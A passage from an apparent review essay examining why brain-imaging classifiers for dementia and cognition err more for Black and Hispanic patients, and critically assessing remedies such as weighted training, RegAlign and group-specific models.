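This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team grouped people by whether the model classified them correctly. A misclassified high scorer is by definition someone whose scan resembles a low scorer's. A model trained only on misclassified people will therefore learn the reverse of the original pattern, even if a single relationship holds for everybody and the errors come from noise. The link with race and education is more informative, because it doesn't follow from how the team formed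 the groups.

Greene and colleagues found no consistent difference in connectivity between people the models classified correctly and people they misclassified. After the researchers adjusted for all the personal characteristics, most of the relationships between connectivity and test scores remained, so the models had learned something about ability as well as the profile.

### Income, schooling and neighborhood

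Much of the profile may be economic. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek et al., 2026) related 649 variables about ABCD children to their brain scans. Of the 40 variables most strongly associated with functional connectivity, 37 described the child's social and economic circumstances. The strongest, an index of neighborhood opportunity, correlated at up to 0.24 with a single connection, compared with 0.16 for IQ. A model that used all the connections accounted for 16% of the variation in the index.

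The team then trained models to predict IQ using only children from better-off neighborhoods, among whom IQ and neighborhood were unrelated, and the models failed. They worked when the training set included children from poorer neighborhoods, but they predicted neighborhood better than IQ. IQ may also have varied less among the children from better-off neighborhoods, which would make prediction harder. But the models predicted neighborhood without being trained to, which is strong evidence that they relied on a shortcut.

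Race enters this study indirectly, through where children live. Among the 6,505 ABCD children in *Population-level normative models reveal race- and socioeconomic-related variability in cortical thickness*, about 52% of Black children and 14% of White children lived in households with incomes under $50,000. A model that estimates IQ partly from signs of a poor neighborhood will tend to underestimate Black children's IQ. Li and colleagues found the same error on several cognitive tests. They had matched the children on parental education, but that captures only part of the difference between neighborhoods.

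Marek and his colleagues found the brain pattern linked to neighborhood again in 32,572 British adults, 95% of them White, so it isn't just a marker of race. The pattern was strongest in the brain's movement and sensory regions and resembled the known effects of stress and poor sleep, so they suggest that stress and poor sleep link poverty to the brain. This remains a hypothesis because they observed the children without changing anyone's sleep or income.

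Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, used mediation analysis to try to trace the path from race to connectivity in 101 African American and 721 White young adults from HCP. The method estimates the path through a factor such as education by multiplying two associations. For education, these are the association between race and schooling (−0.353) and the association between schooling and connectivity (0.080), which give a path of about −0.028. The path through substance use is about −0.026, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. Income was more strongly associated with race, but its path was not consistently significant.

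These effects are small, and the analysis assumes the direction of cause and effect. The data come from one point in time, so they can't show whether schooling changed the brain or whether something earlier, such as childhood poverty, affected both. The brain measure was a single summary that captures about 23% of the variation in connectivity. After adjusting for education and income, the same team could still identify a person's recorded race from connectivity 85% of the time, so two or three survey questions evidently don't capture what race stands in for.

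Adjusting for more variables may not separate the causes. In *Dimensions of early life adversity and their associations with functional brain organisation*, most associations between childhood adversity and connectivity in ABCD weakened when researchers added race to the analysis. Race and hardship overlap so much in these data that controlling for one removes part of the other.

Han and colleagues also report that connections which differ by race tend to lie in regions where certain genes are more active. The gene data came from the brains of six donors, none of them HCP participants, so this overlap can't show that genes cause the differences between the groups.

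None of these three studies measured diagnostic errors, but schooling could plausibly affect them. People with more education often keep functioning longer as the brain shrinks, so at diagnosis they may have lost more tissue than less educated patients at the same stage of symptoms. A classifier would then miss less educated patients more often. Hispanic patients in Ho and colleagues' sample averaged about four fewer years of schooling than White patients. The team could test this without comparing racial groups, by checking whether the model misses more of the less educated among its 1,490 White patients.

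### Head movement and head shape

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared eight personal and scan-related characteristics with the errors of models that predicted over 100 behavioral measures (*How does machine learning bias in prediction of behavioral phenotypes relate to individual characteristics*). They used two cohorts of children and adolescents (4,278 and 432 people) and one of young adults (784). Head motion, head shape and size, and sex or gender were consistently related to the errors on multiple measures. Predictions of emotional, social and mental health measures in the younger cohorts were the most affected.

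Movement during the scan is a plausible cause of the gaps. It inflates estimates of functional connectivity, and processing can't remove the effect completely, according to *Increasing the representation of minoritized youth for inclusive and reproducible brain-behavior associations*. In the Yale data, high scorers who moved more were misclassified more often (a correlation of 0.48), and low scorers who moved more were misclassified less often (−0.40). The models had apparently learned to associate signs of movement with low scores.

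Removing the worst scans can exclude a larger share of Black children than of White children. Fields and colleagues had behavioral data on 6,913 White and 2,094 Black children, but their imaging sample kept 56% of the White children and 40% of the Black children, partly because more of the Black children's scans failed quality checks. The remaining Black children may be less typical of their group than the remaining White children.

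Movement can't be the whole explanation for racial gaps in these models. Li and colleagues paired Black and White participants with similar amounts of movement and still found larger errors for Black participants on many measures. Wu and colleagues show which characteristics are associated with errors, but they don't show that racial gaps disappear among people who move equally little.

Head size matters more for structural scans. The usual correction divides by the volume inside the skull or adjusts for it. *The normalizing properties of intracranial volume across race and sex* reports that this removes most of the variation in regional volumes associated with race and sex. However, *Mapping the structure and microstructure of the adolescent brain* warns that the choice of correction can create or erase apparent group differences. Ho and colleagues aligned the average volumes of healthy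 people across groups, which should have corrected for any average difference in head size, so head size is unlikely to have caused the accuracy gaps they found.

### When training and test patients differ

Benkarim, Paquola and colleagues (2022), in *Population heterogeneity in clinical cohorts affects the predictive accuracy of brain imaging*, predicted diagnoses of autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and anxiety rather than dementia. They defined diversity by age, sex and scanning site. They did not include race in the analysis but suggested that later studies do so.

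The researchers combined age, sex and site into one number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a person has the diagnosis given only those three characteristics. They paired each patient with a healthy person who had a similar score, ranked the pairs by score and cut the ranking into ten equal parts. They then trained a classifier on five parts and tested it on each of the other five, repeating this for all 252 ways of choosing the training parts. A larger difference in scores between the training and test participants meant that the two groups were less alike.

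For autism, the two cohorts gave opposite results. In ABIDE, a multi-site autism dataset with 145 pairs, the AUC fell as the test participants became less like the training participants (a correlation of −0.67). In the Healthy Brain Network, with 63 pairs, it rose (0.41). Sex seems to explain much of the conflict. Only 5 of the 290 people in ABIDE were female, compared with 45 of 126 in the Healthy Brain Network. When the team analyzed males and females in the Healthy Brain Network separately, accuracy fell as the test participants became less like the training participants, as it had in ABIDE.

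When the training and test participants in ABIDE were similar, the classifier detected about 66% of people with autism. When they were least similar, it classified most people as healthy and detected only about 24% of those with autism, while it recognised healthy people about as well as before. The 24% assumes that a figure published as false positives is really the false negatives, because the balanced sample has too few healthy people for the published label to be correct. A model can therefore keep its specificity in an unfamiliar group and still miss most of the patients in that group.

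Adjusting the scans for age, sex and site beforehand hardly helped. The correlation in ABIDE weakened only from −0.67 to −0.54 with ordinary regression and to −0.60 with ComBat, the method that Ho and colleagues' harmonization is based on. The participants were already matched on the same characteristics, so the adjustment had little left to remove. The 252 runs also reuse the same people, which makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

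The study makes it more plausible that a model trained mostly on one kind of patient will fail on another by missing diagnoses. It can't show that race affects accuracy the way age or site does. It does suggest checking age and site first, because a racial group that comes mostly from one clinic, like the Black participants in iSTAGING, differs from the others in site as well as race.

### Vascular disease and mixed brain disease

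The results of Ho and colleagues help narrow down the clinical causes. If a group's dementia is harder to see on a scan, a model trained only on that group should also be less accurate. The Hispanic-only model was as accurate as the White-only model, so harder-to-see disease is a poor explanation for the gap between Hispanic and White patients. It remains a real possibility for Black patients, because the Black-only model still missed 28% of them.

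One possible cause of the gaps is damage to small blood vessels, which high blood pressure and diabetes promote. Dementia often has more than one cause, and vessel damage can help cause it before Alzheimer's disease has shrunk the hippocampus much. In *Mixed pathology is more likely in black than white decedents with Alzheimer dementia* (2015), Barnes, Leurgans and colleagues examined the brains of 41 Black and 81 White people who had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia. The groups were similar in age, sex, schooling and cognition near death. About 71% of the Black patients had Alzheimer's changes along with signs of another disease, such as Lewy bodies (protein clumps inside nerve cells) or strokes, compared with 51% of the White patients.

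An invented example shows how this could affect a classifier. At the earlier cut-off of −0.75, the model detects 77% of typical patients, who average −1.5. If patients with a second disease have only half as much shrinkage when they develop dementia, they average −0.75 and the model detects half of them. If they make up 20% of group A's patients and 40% of group B's, sensitivity is 72% in group A and 66% in group B, while specificity is the same in both. A separate model for group B wouldn't help unless the second disease had its own distinct effect on the volumes.

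Vessel damage often shows up better on another kind of scan, a type of MRI called FLAIR, where it appears as bright spots in the white matter called white matter hyperintensities. *Biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease in Black and/or African American ADNI participants* (Groechel, Tripodis and colleagues, 2023) studied 85 Black people, 78 of whom had usable FLAIR scans. The volume of these spots differed between the diagnostic groups and was greater with more impairment. The usual signs of Alzheimer's disease also differed between the groups: thinner cortex in five of seven regions, a smaller hippocampus, less amyloid in spinal fluid (because it builds up in the brain instead) and more tau.

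This study is useful evidence that Alzheimer's disease leaves its familiar signs in Black patients, so a classifier should be able to learn them. It doesn't show whether the signs are weaker than in White patients, because the team chose not to compare races, arguing that such comparisons mislead when one group's volunteers represent their population less well than the other's.

The best-known comparison is *Assessment of Racial Disparities in Biomarkers for Alzheimer Disease* (2019), in which Morris, Schindler and colleagues studied 1,082 White and 173 African American participants. Amyloid levels were similar in the two groups, but African American participants had less tau in their spinal fluid. The difference appeared only among carriers of APOE ε4, the strongest common risk gene for late-onset Alzheimer's disease. Groechel and colleagues cite later studies in which APOE ε4 seems to raise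 the risk of Alzheimer's less in Black people than in White people.

Lower tau could affect classifiers that use spinal fluid or tau scans, including some that Yuan and colleagues and Gibbs and colleagues tested. With a cut-off chosen for White patients, such a classifier would miss more Black patients who carry the gene. The implications for structural MRI are unclear, because tau in spinal fluid is only loosely related to the volume of any brain region. No team has checked whether the patients an MRI classifier misses have more vessel damage or less tau.

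### Who volunteers

Recruitment could also produce differences. Black participants in ADNI have about 16 years of schooling, equivalent to a college degree, but only about 25% of Black Americans aged 25 and older have a college degree, according to census figures cited by Groechel and colleagues. The 85 people in their study came from 41 sites, or about two per site, which makes it hard to separate a clinic's recruiting habits from the characteristics of its Black patients.

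Centers may also recruit patients from different racial groups in different ways. Perhaps a larger share of White participants came through memory clinics and a larger share of Black participants through community outreach. That could explain why dementia is half as common among Black participants as among White participants in the NACC and SCAN sample, the reverse of the national pattern. Patients recruited in these two ways could also differ in how severe and how typical their disease is. A model's errors would then differ by race in the dataset, but the gap might be much smaller or reversed among patients at an ordinary hospital.

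Selection is hard to study within a cohort because people who did not take part have no scans. Researchers can compare volunteers with census or health survey data, as Groechel and colleagues did for schooling, and reweight the volunteers to match. Reweighting corrects only for characteristics measured in both datasets.

### Wrong or late diagnoses

Doctors may also misdiagnose some groups more often, partly because they rely on memory and thinking tests. Greene and colleagues point out that African American and Hispanic people tend to score lower on these tests, which researchers have attributed to differences in school quality, cultural background and neighborhood. If doctors apply the same threshold to everyone, they will diagnose some healthy people in these groups as impaired. A classifier may correctly label these people's scans as healthy, but the researchers will count them as missed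 patients.

Wrong diagnoses could account for the whole gap that Ho and colleagues found if about a quarter of the Black participants diagnosed with dementia were actually healthy. Their pooled model missed 11.5% of White patients and 30% of Black patients, and it flagged about 14% of healthy Black participants. The estimate assumes that the White diagnoses are all correct and that the model's true miss rate for Black patients is also 11.5%.

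Wrong diagnoses of healthy people could account for a few points of the accuracy gap, but probably not for most of it. Black patients with a recorded score averaged 18.2 points on the Mini-Mental State Examination, and healthy Black participants averaged 27.9. If a quarter of the Black patients were really healthy, the rest would have to average about 15 points, which is hard to believe because the White patients averaged 21.0.

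It is more plausible that doctors misidentified the disease causing the dementia than that they misdiagnosed dementia itself. The amyloid scans in ADNI showed that doctors often mistake another disease for Alzheimer's. If they make this mistake more often with Black patients, a model trained to recognise Alzheimer's shrinkage will miss more Black patients. That would also fit the autopsy results, since patients with several diseases are harder to diagnose.

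Black and Hispanic patients wait longer for a diagnosis, which should make their dementia easier to detect on a scan, because patients diagnosed later have usually lost more brain tissue. The delays may therefore hide some of the gap in these datasets. They also mean that some people listed as healthy in a cohort are already ill, so a model that flags them will seem to raise a false alarm.

The most direct test would be to score an existing model only on patients whose amyloid scans confirm Alzheimer's disease and healthy people whose scans are clear. HABS-HD, the Texas cohort, has amyloid and tau scans from all three of its racial and ethnic groups. If the racial gap in missed patients shrank in this subset, the likely cause would be inaccurate diagnoses or other brain diseases, and training on a different mix of people would do little to close the gap.

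## Training methods meant to close the gaps, and the dispute over them

Researchers can try to close a racial gap by changing how they train the model, even if they don't know what causes the gap. One laboratory argues that ordinary good practice can do much to narrow it. Other teams give extra influence to a small number of people from the group the model serves badly. The largest published improvement comes from RegAlign, a training method by Ho and colleagues that raised balanced accuracy by 8 to 10 points for Black and Hispanic participants. That improvement is hard to explain, though, and a simpler method of the same kind gave Black patients no benefit in Alzheimer's diagnosis.

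### The case for ordinary good practice

Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023), in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*, built classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism. Their Alzheimer's data came from iSTAGING, whose participants were about 71% White, 9% Black and 1.5% Asian. They first trained a plain neural network after dropping missing values. For the more careful training, they filled each missing value with the median, rescaled skewed measurements and recorded which values had been missing. Software then tried many algorithms and settings and combined the best into an ensemble. They didn't harmonize the scans.

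For each model, they calculated every subgroup's AUC on five held-out test sets and tested whether the average AUCs differed significantly between subgroups, using a strict threshold of p < 0.01.

| Model | AUC, Alzheimer's | p-value for race | AUC, schizophrenia | p-value for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.924 | Above 0.01 | 0.806 | Above 0.01 |
| Same network, careful training | 0.924 | 0.98 | 0.762 | 0.78 |
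| Ensemble, scans only | 0.935 | Above 0.01 | 0.811 | Above 0.01 |
| Ensemble, scans and other data | 0.968 | 0.57 | 0.866 | 0.998 |

Careful training removed some gaps. The plain network ranked women with Alzheimer's disease more accurately than men, and people over 80 less accurately than younger people, but neither difference was significant after careful training. The plain network had no significant racial gap in AUC, however, so the experiment can't show that careful training removes one.

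The paper's test also can't rule out a racial gap. The published p-values match a test on 15 numbers, one AUC for each of three racial groups in each of five test sets. Such tests usually report the size of a difference as Cohen's *f*, the spread of the group averages divided by the spread within groups, and researchers conventionally call 0.4 large. With 15 numbers, *f* has to exceed about 1.07 before the p-value falls below 0.01. The ensemble that used all the data had an *f* of 0.31 for race, and the paper counts it as unbiased.

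The fairness metrics are better evidence, because some of them count errors at a cut-off. The ensembles had smaller racial gaps than the plain network in both demographic parity and equalized odds. They also did better on three other metrics, with one exception in autism. One of the three was predictive parity, which means that a positive result is equally likely to be right in each group. However, Wang and colleagues don't report the share of Black patients whom any model missed, so it's unclear how much these improvements would matter in a clinic.

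The most accurate ensemble received race, genetic risk and a score on the Mini-Mental State Examination as well as the scan. Doctors also use such scores in diagnosis, so the model can partly reproduce their diagnoses, including their mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that careful training can't correct for different rates of misdiagnosis.

Ho and colleagues also tuned their model's settings, and they harmonized the scans and balanced the groups, but their pooled model still missed 30% of Black patients.

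### The objections and the reply

Holm, Petersen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in context*, raised three objections. A model may be unable to perform equally well for every group on every measure, so equalizing one measure can make another less equal. Deciding which inequalities are unacceptable is an ethical question, so anyone who equalizes the AUC should explain why that measure matters most. Which inequalities are unacceptable also depends on what the model is for. In their heart disease example, a screening program might want equal sensitivity to avoid missing future strokes, while a decision about an invasive procedure also has to take false positives into account.

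They add that better training is unlikely to remove bias that comes from poor representation or poor data quality.

In *Reply to Holm et al.* (2023), Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos agreed with nearly all of this. They said they had never claimed that careful training was sufficient, that their metrics suited every situation or that algorithms could eliminate bias, and they pointed out that their title says "mitigated". But their abstract goes further and calls the models "unbiased under multiple fairness metrics".

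The objection about conflicting measures matters a great deal for dementia, because a model can have the same AUC in two groups and still miss more patients in one of them. Wang and colleagues partly answer it by reporting equalized odds, which would detect that difference. The remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Both sides think good training helps but can't repair bad data, and neither letter gives new evidence on how much of the racial gap comes from training and how much from data.

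### Weighting a few people heavily

The same laboratory went beyond good practice in the study by Wang, Erus and colleagues, which adapts a model to a small group using 10% of that group's data. The model minimizes

(1 − α) × (average loss in the large group) + α × (average loss in the small group)

The loss for each person is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the small group counts. Ordinary pooling is the same as setting α to the small group's share of the data. With the 1,537 White participants in the Alzheimer's sample and 10% of the 225 Black participants (about 22 people), that share is 1.4%. Setting α to 0.5 makes each Black participant count about 70 times as much as each White participant.

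The team justifies the method with an upper bound on the model's error in the small group:

best possible error + 4√[(α²/*n* + (1 − α)²/*m*) × (*V* − log δ)] + 2(1 − α)*d*

Here *n* and *m* are the numbers of people from the small and large groups, *V* measures how flexible the model is, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d* measures how different the two groups' data are. The square root reflects the error from having too few people, and the last term reflects the error from learning from people who differ from the target group. If the groups are identical, *d* is 0 and ordinary pooling gives the lowest bound. If *n* exceeds 4(*V* − log δ)/*d*², training on the small group alone gives the lowest bound. For a linear classifier with 145 brain volumes and δ = 0.05, that threshold is about 600/*d*². At *d* = 0.5 it would be about 2,400 people, more than the number of Black or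 Hispanic participants in any dementia dataset described so far. Like other worst-case results, the bound probably overstates the number needed.

Nobody can measure *d* or *V* precisely, so the team chose α by cross-validation. The published range for α, 0.5 to 0.91, is odd because the team advises using a small α when the target group is small. The description may have swapped the two groups' weights. If it did, each Black participant counted between 7 and 70 times as much as a White participant. If it didn't, each counted between 70 and 700 times as much. The search did not include ordinary pooling in either case.

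The table shows the ensemble models' AUC for Alzheimer's diagnosis. Their inputs included clinical measurements, genetic risk, race and cognitive scores as well as brain volumes.

| Tested on | Other group | Other group's data only | Plus 10% of the tested group | 80% of the tested group only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| Black | Asian | 0.744 | 0.899 | 0.967 |
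| Asian | White | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.888 |
| Asian | Black | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.888 |
| White | Black | 0.925 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| White | Asian | 0.793 | 0.926 | 0.959 |

Adding data from Black participants to data from White participants did not improve the model's accuracy for Black participants. A model trained only on White participants already ranked Black patients as well as one trained on Black participants, so there was little room for improvement. The method helped most when the other group was very small, such as the 28 Asian participants, but that is not a realistic way to build a model for White patients.

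The team lists Asian participants among the groups that improved, but its own figures show their AUC falling by 0.01 in both comparisons. Ten percent of 28 is about three people. If α was at least 0.5, each of them counted as much as more than 500 White participants, so any peculiarity in their data would have strongly affected the model. The abstract also claims an AUC above 0.95 in every target group, but the best adapted model reached only 0.939 for people over 80 and 0.937 for men.

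These results seem to contradict those of Ho and colleagues, whose model trained only on White participants missed 34% of Black patients. Different inputs could explain part of this, because cognitive scores make the diagnosis much easier. The measure used could explain some of the rest, because the AUC does not depend on the cut-off. Wang, Erus and colleagues report smaller differences in equalized odds after weighting, for race and the other attributes, but they do not give error rates for each group.

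They also tested eight published adaptation methods. Several are meant to make the model's internal features indistinguishable between the two groups. None clearly beat ordinary training on the large group alone. The team's explanation is that when a difference between groups is related to the disease, removing it also removes information about the disease.

### The result for mild cognitive impairment

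The most striking racial result in that study is an AUC of 0.945 for a model trained on White data plus 10% of the Black data, compared with 0.825 for a model trained on Black data alone. These AUCs are for predicting the course of MCI, not for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained models to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, then used them to distinguish people with MCI who developed Alzheimer's disease within three years from those who returned to normal cognition. They used 20% of the MCI participants to fit a simple rule that turned the models' scores into predictions, and tested the rule on the others.

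The MCI sample contains only 12 Black participants. If their outcomes followed the same proportions as the whole sample, about six progressed, five stayed stable and one returned to normal. The standard deviations across the five test rounds were 0.048 and 0.170, so the two results overlap, and both could depend on one or two people.

Doctors would find it more useful to distinguish people whose MCI will progress from those whose MCI will stay stable. On this task, the AUC for Black participants was 0.955 when the model was trained on White data alone, 0.917 with White data plus 10% of the Black data, and 0.910 with Black data alone, so adding Black data to the White data lowered the score. The White model scored 1.000 for the 11 Asian participants, but a group that small can tell us little. The team says that better diagnosis did not carry over to this task for Black and Asian participants,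 and blames the shortage of data.

### Three remedies that don't use the target group's diagnoses

Ho and colleagues compared RegAlign with three other remedies on their balanced sample of 852 people, using the same XGBoost classifier and harmonized brain volumes for each remedy.

*Correlation removal* changes the measurements. For each region, it estimates how far volume differs by recorded race on average and subtracts that difference. The team then blended the corrected and original volumes:

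final volume = 0.05 × corrected volume + 0.95 × original volume

This method applies only a twentieth of the correction, so if one group's hippocampi were 3% larger on average, they would still be 2.85% larger afterwards. Harmonization had also already aligned the healthy participants' averages, so the method had very little left to correct. It gave the highest balanced accuracy for White participants, 85.2%, but this was not significantly different from the 84.9% without a remedy.

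*Kernel mean matching* leaves the measurements unchanged but gives more weight to people in the source group (the one that supplies most of the training data) whose brain volumes resemble those of the target group, until the weighted source group resembles the target group overall. This helps if the groups have different mixes of brains but the same relationship between brain and diagnosis, and can't help if that relationship differs. The team set the limits on the weights so loosely that a few people could have received nearly all the weight.

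*Semi-supervised adaptation* uses scans from the target group without their diagnoses. It penalizes scores near 0.5, which pushes each person's predicted probability toward 0 or 1. It then provisionally labels people in the target group as patients or healthy according to the model's own scores, and pulls the average scores of these two sets toward those of the source group. The model can therefore learn from its own mistakes. If it gives a Black patient a score of 0.3, the method treats that patient as healthy and pushes the score down further. This method gave the lowest false negative rate for White participants, 9.1%.

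### How RegAlign works

RegAlign needs a few people from the target group with known diagnoses. It minimizes the sum of three terms:

total loss = source loss + τ × target loss + λ × alignment loss

The numbers τ and λ set how much the last two terms count. The source loss is the average over the source group of

(1 − *p*)^γ × (−log *p*)

where *p* is again the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. The factor (1 − *p*)^γ, known as focal weighting, makes the model concentrate on difficult cases. If γ is 2, for example, a person with *p* = 0.9 adds 0.001 to the sum and a person with *p* = 0.6 adds 0.082, or about 78 times as much. Without the factor, the second person would add only about five times as much.

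The target loss has the same form, with its own γ, but multiplies each patient's contribution by a number greater than 1, so the model is penalized more for missing a patient than for wrongly flagging a healthy person.

The alignment loss compares average scores in the two groups:

(target patients' average − source patients' average)² + (target healthy average − source healthy average)²

If patients average 0.80 in the source group and 0.65 in the target group, the first part of the term is 0.15², or 0.0225. The term pushes the model to score patients similarly in both groups. It doesn't guarantee equal error rates, because groups with the same average can have different numbers of people below the cut-off.

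### What RegAlign achieved

The table gives balanced accuracy for the ordinary method and for RegAlign.

| Group tested | Pooled, ordinary | Pooled, RegAlign | Own group only, ordinary | Own group only, RegAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 84.9% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 84.7% |
| Black | 77.9% | 86.4% | 79.7% | 85.2% |
| Hispanic | 77.7% | 87.8% | 83.5% | 86.1% |

With ordinary training, Black and Hispanic participants got better results from their own group's model than from the pooled model. With RegAlign, the pooled model did better for them by 1 or 2 points, which is well within the margin of error. If these results hold up, whether pooling harms any group depends on the training method.

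The 8- and 10-point gains under pooled training are too large to be chance. The corrected margin of error is 6 or 7 points, and that overstates the uncertainty because I treated the two methods' results as unrelated.

The next table shows the pooled model's errors. RegAlign's figures for White patients and all the false positive rates were calculated by combining the published numbers.

| Group | Missed patients, ordinary | Missed patients, RegAlign | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, RegAlign |
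|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.5% | 10.3% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Black | 30.0% | 14.7% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Hispanic | 25.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% | 13.3% |

RegAlign closed most of the gap in missed patients but created a gap in false positives. Healthy White and Hispanic participants had the same false positive rate under ordinary training, but under RegAlign the White rate was 6 points higher. Ho and colleagues report remaining gaps in balanced accuracy of 1.4 and 2.8 points, but these now favor Black and Hispanic participants.

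It's not clear where such large gains come from. If scores follow bell curves, moving the cut-off alone would raise the ordinary pooled model from 77.9% to about 79% for Black participants and would barely change the Hispanic figure, which is too little to explain the gains. Focal weighting should help everyone, but White participants hardly gained. The remaining candidate is the use of the target group's diagnoses, but the balanced sample already includes all 142 Hispanic dementia patients in the NACC and SCAN data. If the ordinary pooled model had trained on everyone outside the test set, RegAlign had no further Hispanic patients to learn from, and a 10-point gain from reweighting the same people would be remarkable. If the ordinary model had trained on fewer people, some of the gain may come from extra data. Any overlap between the adaptation and test groups would also inflate the result,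 so a team trying to reproduce it should check for that first.

The comparison also gave RegAlign an advantage, because none of the other three remedies used diagnoses from the target group. Weighted training uses them too, and it is much simpler. Testing RegAlign and weighted training with the same labeled participants would show whether the focal and alignment terms improve on weighted training.

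### The cost in false alarms

RegAlign, applied to a model trained only on White people, cut the share of patients missed from 34% to 20% among Black participants and from 36% to 18% among Hispanic participants. It also raised the false-alarm rate from about 11% to 18% in both groups. Some of the improvement in accuracy comes from a lower cut-off. In the bell-curve model, lowering the cut-off alone would have produced about half of the gain in balanced accuracy for Black participants.

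The results were similar when the team trained on Hispanic people only. RegAlign reduced the share of Hispanic patients missed from 17.6% to 9.5% but raised the false positive rate from 15.4% to 18.3%. Among 1,000 older Hispanic Americans, about 122 of whom would have Alzheimer's disease, the model would detect about 10 more patients and wrongly flag about 25 more healthy people. A clinic that follows up each positive result with a blood test or amyloid scan might accept that trade-off, but it would be harder to justify if a positive result led straight to treatment.

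Ho and colleagues report that RegAlign also gave the best balance between high accuracy and small racial gaps in their external data. This is encouraging because these data include images from other clinics and scanners, but they contain too few Black and Hispanic patients to measure the remaining gaps precisely.

### Adapting a model with ten people

Lal Khakpoor, van der Vliet and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Domain Adaptation Mitigates Cross-Ethnicity Prediction Error in Neuroimaging-Based Cognitive Prediction*, tested how few people adaptation needs. They used the ABCD study of American children to predict a cognitive score rather than a disease. For each of 80 sets of MRI measurements, they trained models on White children, then added between 10 and 100 Black children. The adapted models gave the added children more weight than the White children, while the comparison models weighted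 all children equally.

The simplest of four methods, balanced weighting, did best on average. It gave Black children 80% of the total weight, however few there were. With 10 Black and 2,000 White children, each Black child would count 800 times as much as a White child. Of the other three methods, one repeatedly lowered the weight of White children whose data contradicted the pattern in Black children, one gave the White model's prediction to a second model as an input, and one mixed the fitted weights of two separate models. The last two were unstable with fewer than 30 Black children.

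Adaptation clearly reduced errors for structural measurements, where the White-trained models had the largest racial gaps. It did almost nothing for functional connectivity, where the gaps were smallest, and sometimes made predictions slightly worse.

eLife's public reviews of the preprint identify several weaknesses. One reviewer estimated from the graphs that ten Black children reduced the error by roughly 10% to 20% for some structural measurements, and found that number of children "shockingly low". The reviewer suspected that the ten children mainly shifted the model's average prediction, without teaching it a new link between brain and cognition. That seems right to me. Ten people can locate a group's average to within about a third of a standard deviation, which is enough to correct a large shift, but they can't determine hundreds of weights.

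The reviewers also wanted to see a model trained only on the same 10 to 100 Black children, and a pooled model that includes race as an input. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell whether weighting does better than the obvious alternatives. The team also didn't report how the adapted models performed for White children, so the lower errors for Black children don't by themselves show a smaller gap.

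### How much data each approach needs

The choice of approach depends largely on how many people with known diagnoses from the minority group a team has data on, and on what else it has access to.

| Approach | People needed from the minority group | Needs the original training data | Needs the patient's recorded race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | Whoever is in the pool | No | No |
| Pooled model with separate cut-offs | Perhaps 100 | No | Yes |
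| Weighted training | Tens to hundreds | Yes | Yes |
| Group-specific model | Hundreds | No | Yes |

The figures are rough, and the one for separate models follows from the invented break-even example.

*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* examines how many people are needed to train models that estimate how far a brain departs from what is normal for its age. Fitting a stable model from scratch took about 200 healthy people, but adapting one already trained on 42,747 people from UK Biobank took about 50. Adaptation required only healthy people, who are much easier to recruit than patients, but the adapted model was reliable only when their ages matched those of the people it would be used on. The study didn't compare racial groups, so it can guide sample sizes but isn't evidence about race.

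Wang, Erus and colleagues argue that adapting a model well requires the original data, not just its fitted weights. This limits who can use weighted training. ADNI and NACC release scans only to researchers who sign data-use agreements, and a company may not share its training data at all. A hospital that buys a finished product can usually only adjust the classification cut-off.

A compromise would be to split only part of the model. *DEAL* (Lee, Park and Moon, 2024) predicted which ADNI participants with MCI would develop Alzheimer's disease. An ordinary network was right for 88% of people under 75 who progressed but only 69% of people aged 75 or over who stayed stable, probably because it mistook normal aging for disease. Their method trains one network on everyone, adjusts its internal features using age, schooling and a cognitive score, and gives each age group its own final layer, so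 only that layer has to be learned from a single group. Lee and colleagues report that this improved accuracy in the worst-served group with several types of network. Nobody seems to have tried it for racial groups in dementia diagnosis, where it looks more promising to me than fully separate models.

### Using a patient's recorded race

Every approach in the table except plain pooling requires clinic staff to record the patient's race and use it to choose a model or cut-off.

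If each racial group had its own model, many patients would have no obvious one. Among the people Ho and colleagues classed as "Other", 137 had dementia, and a Black Hispanic patient would belong to none of their three main groups. Race was not recorded for 287 of the 2,095 people in the iSTAGING Alzheimer's sample, or for 820 of the 1,019 in the schizophrenia data. A person with one Black and one White parent could get different answers from two models, with no principled way to choose between them.

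Judging by its published error gaps, the Black-only model of Ho and colleagues would be right for only about 74% of White participants, compared with 83% for the White-only model. Patients who don't want to state their race, or whom a receptionist classifies by appearance, would risk being assessed with the wrong model.

Leaving race out of a model can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite colorectal cancer models that ignored ethnicity and made more false positive predictions for Hispanic and Asian patients. A pooled model can also still infer race from the scan.

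One eLife reviewer argues that race-specific models are not obviously better than one broadly representative model, or than modeling the social and technical causes of the gap directly. I find the last option the most attractive in the long run. If the gap comes from scanner type, vascular disease or schooling, a model that takes these as inputs would help anyone they affect, including White patients with little schooling, and it could also be used for people of mixed or unlisted race. But this only works once researchers know which factors matter, and some may be hard to measure in a clinic.

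### Whether a fair model stays fair elsewhere

A correction that makes a model fair at one hospital may make it unfair at another. In the earlier cut-off example, a separate cut-off for group B made up for its shifted measurements. If that shift came from the first hospital's scanner, then at a second hospital without the shift, the same cut-off would miss 15% of group B's patients and wrongly flag 33% of its healthy people.

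Wang, Erus and colleagues cite a similar case from dermatology, where the largest gap between age groups grew sharply when researchers moved a skin lesion model to a new hospital. Ho and colleagues' conclusions also changed between datasets. The training group that best equalized false negative rates differed between the balanced sample and the external data. Training on everyone best equalized false positive rates in the balanced sample, but training on White people did so in the external data.

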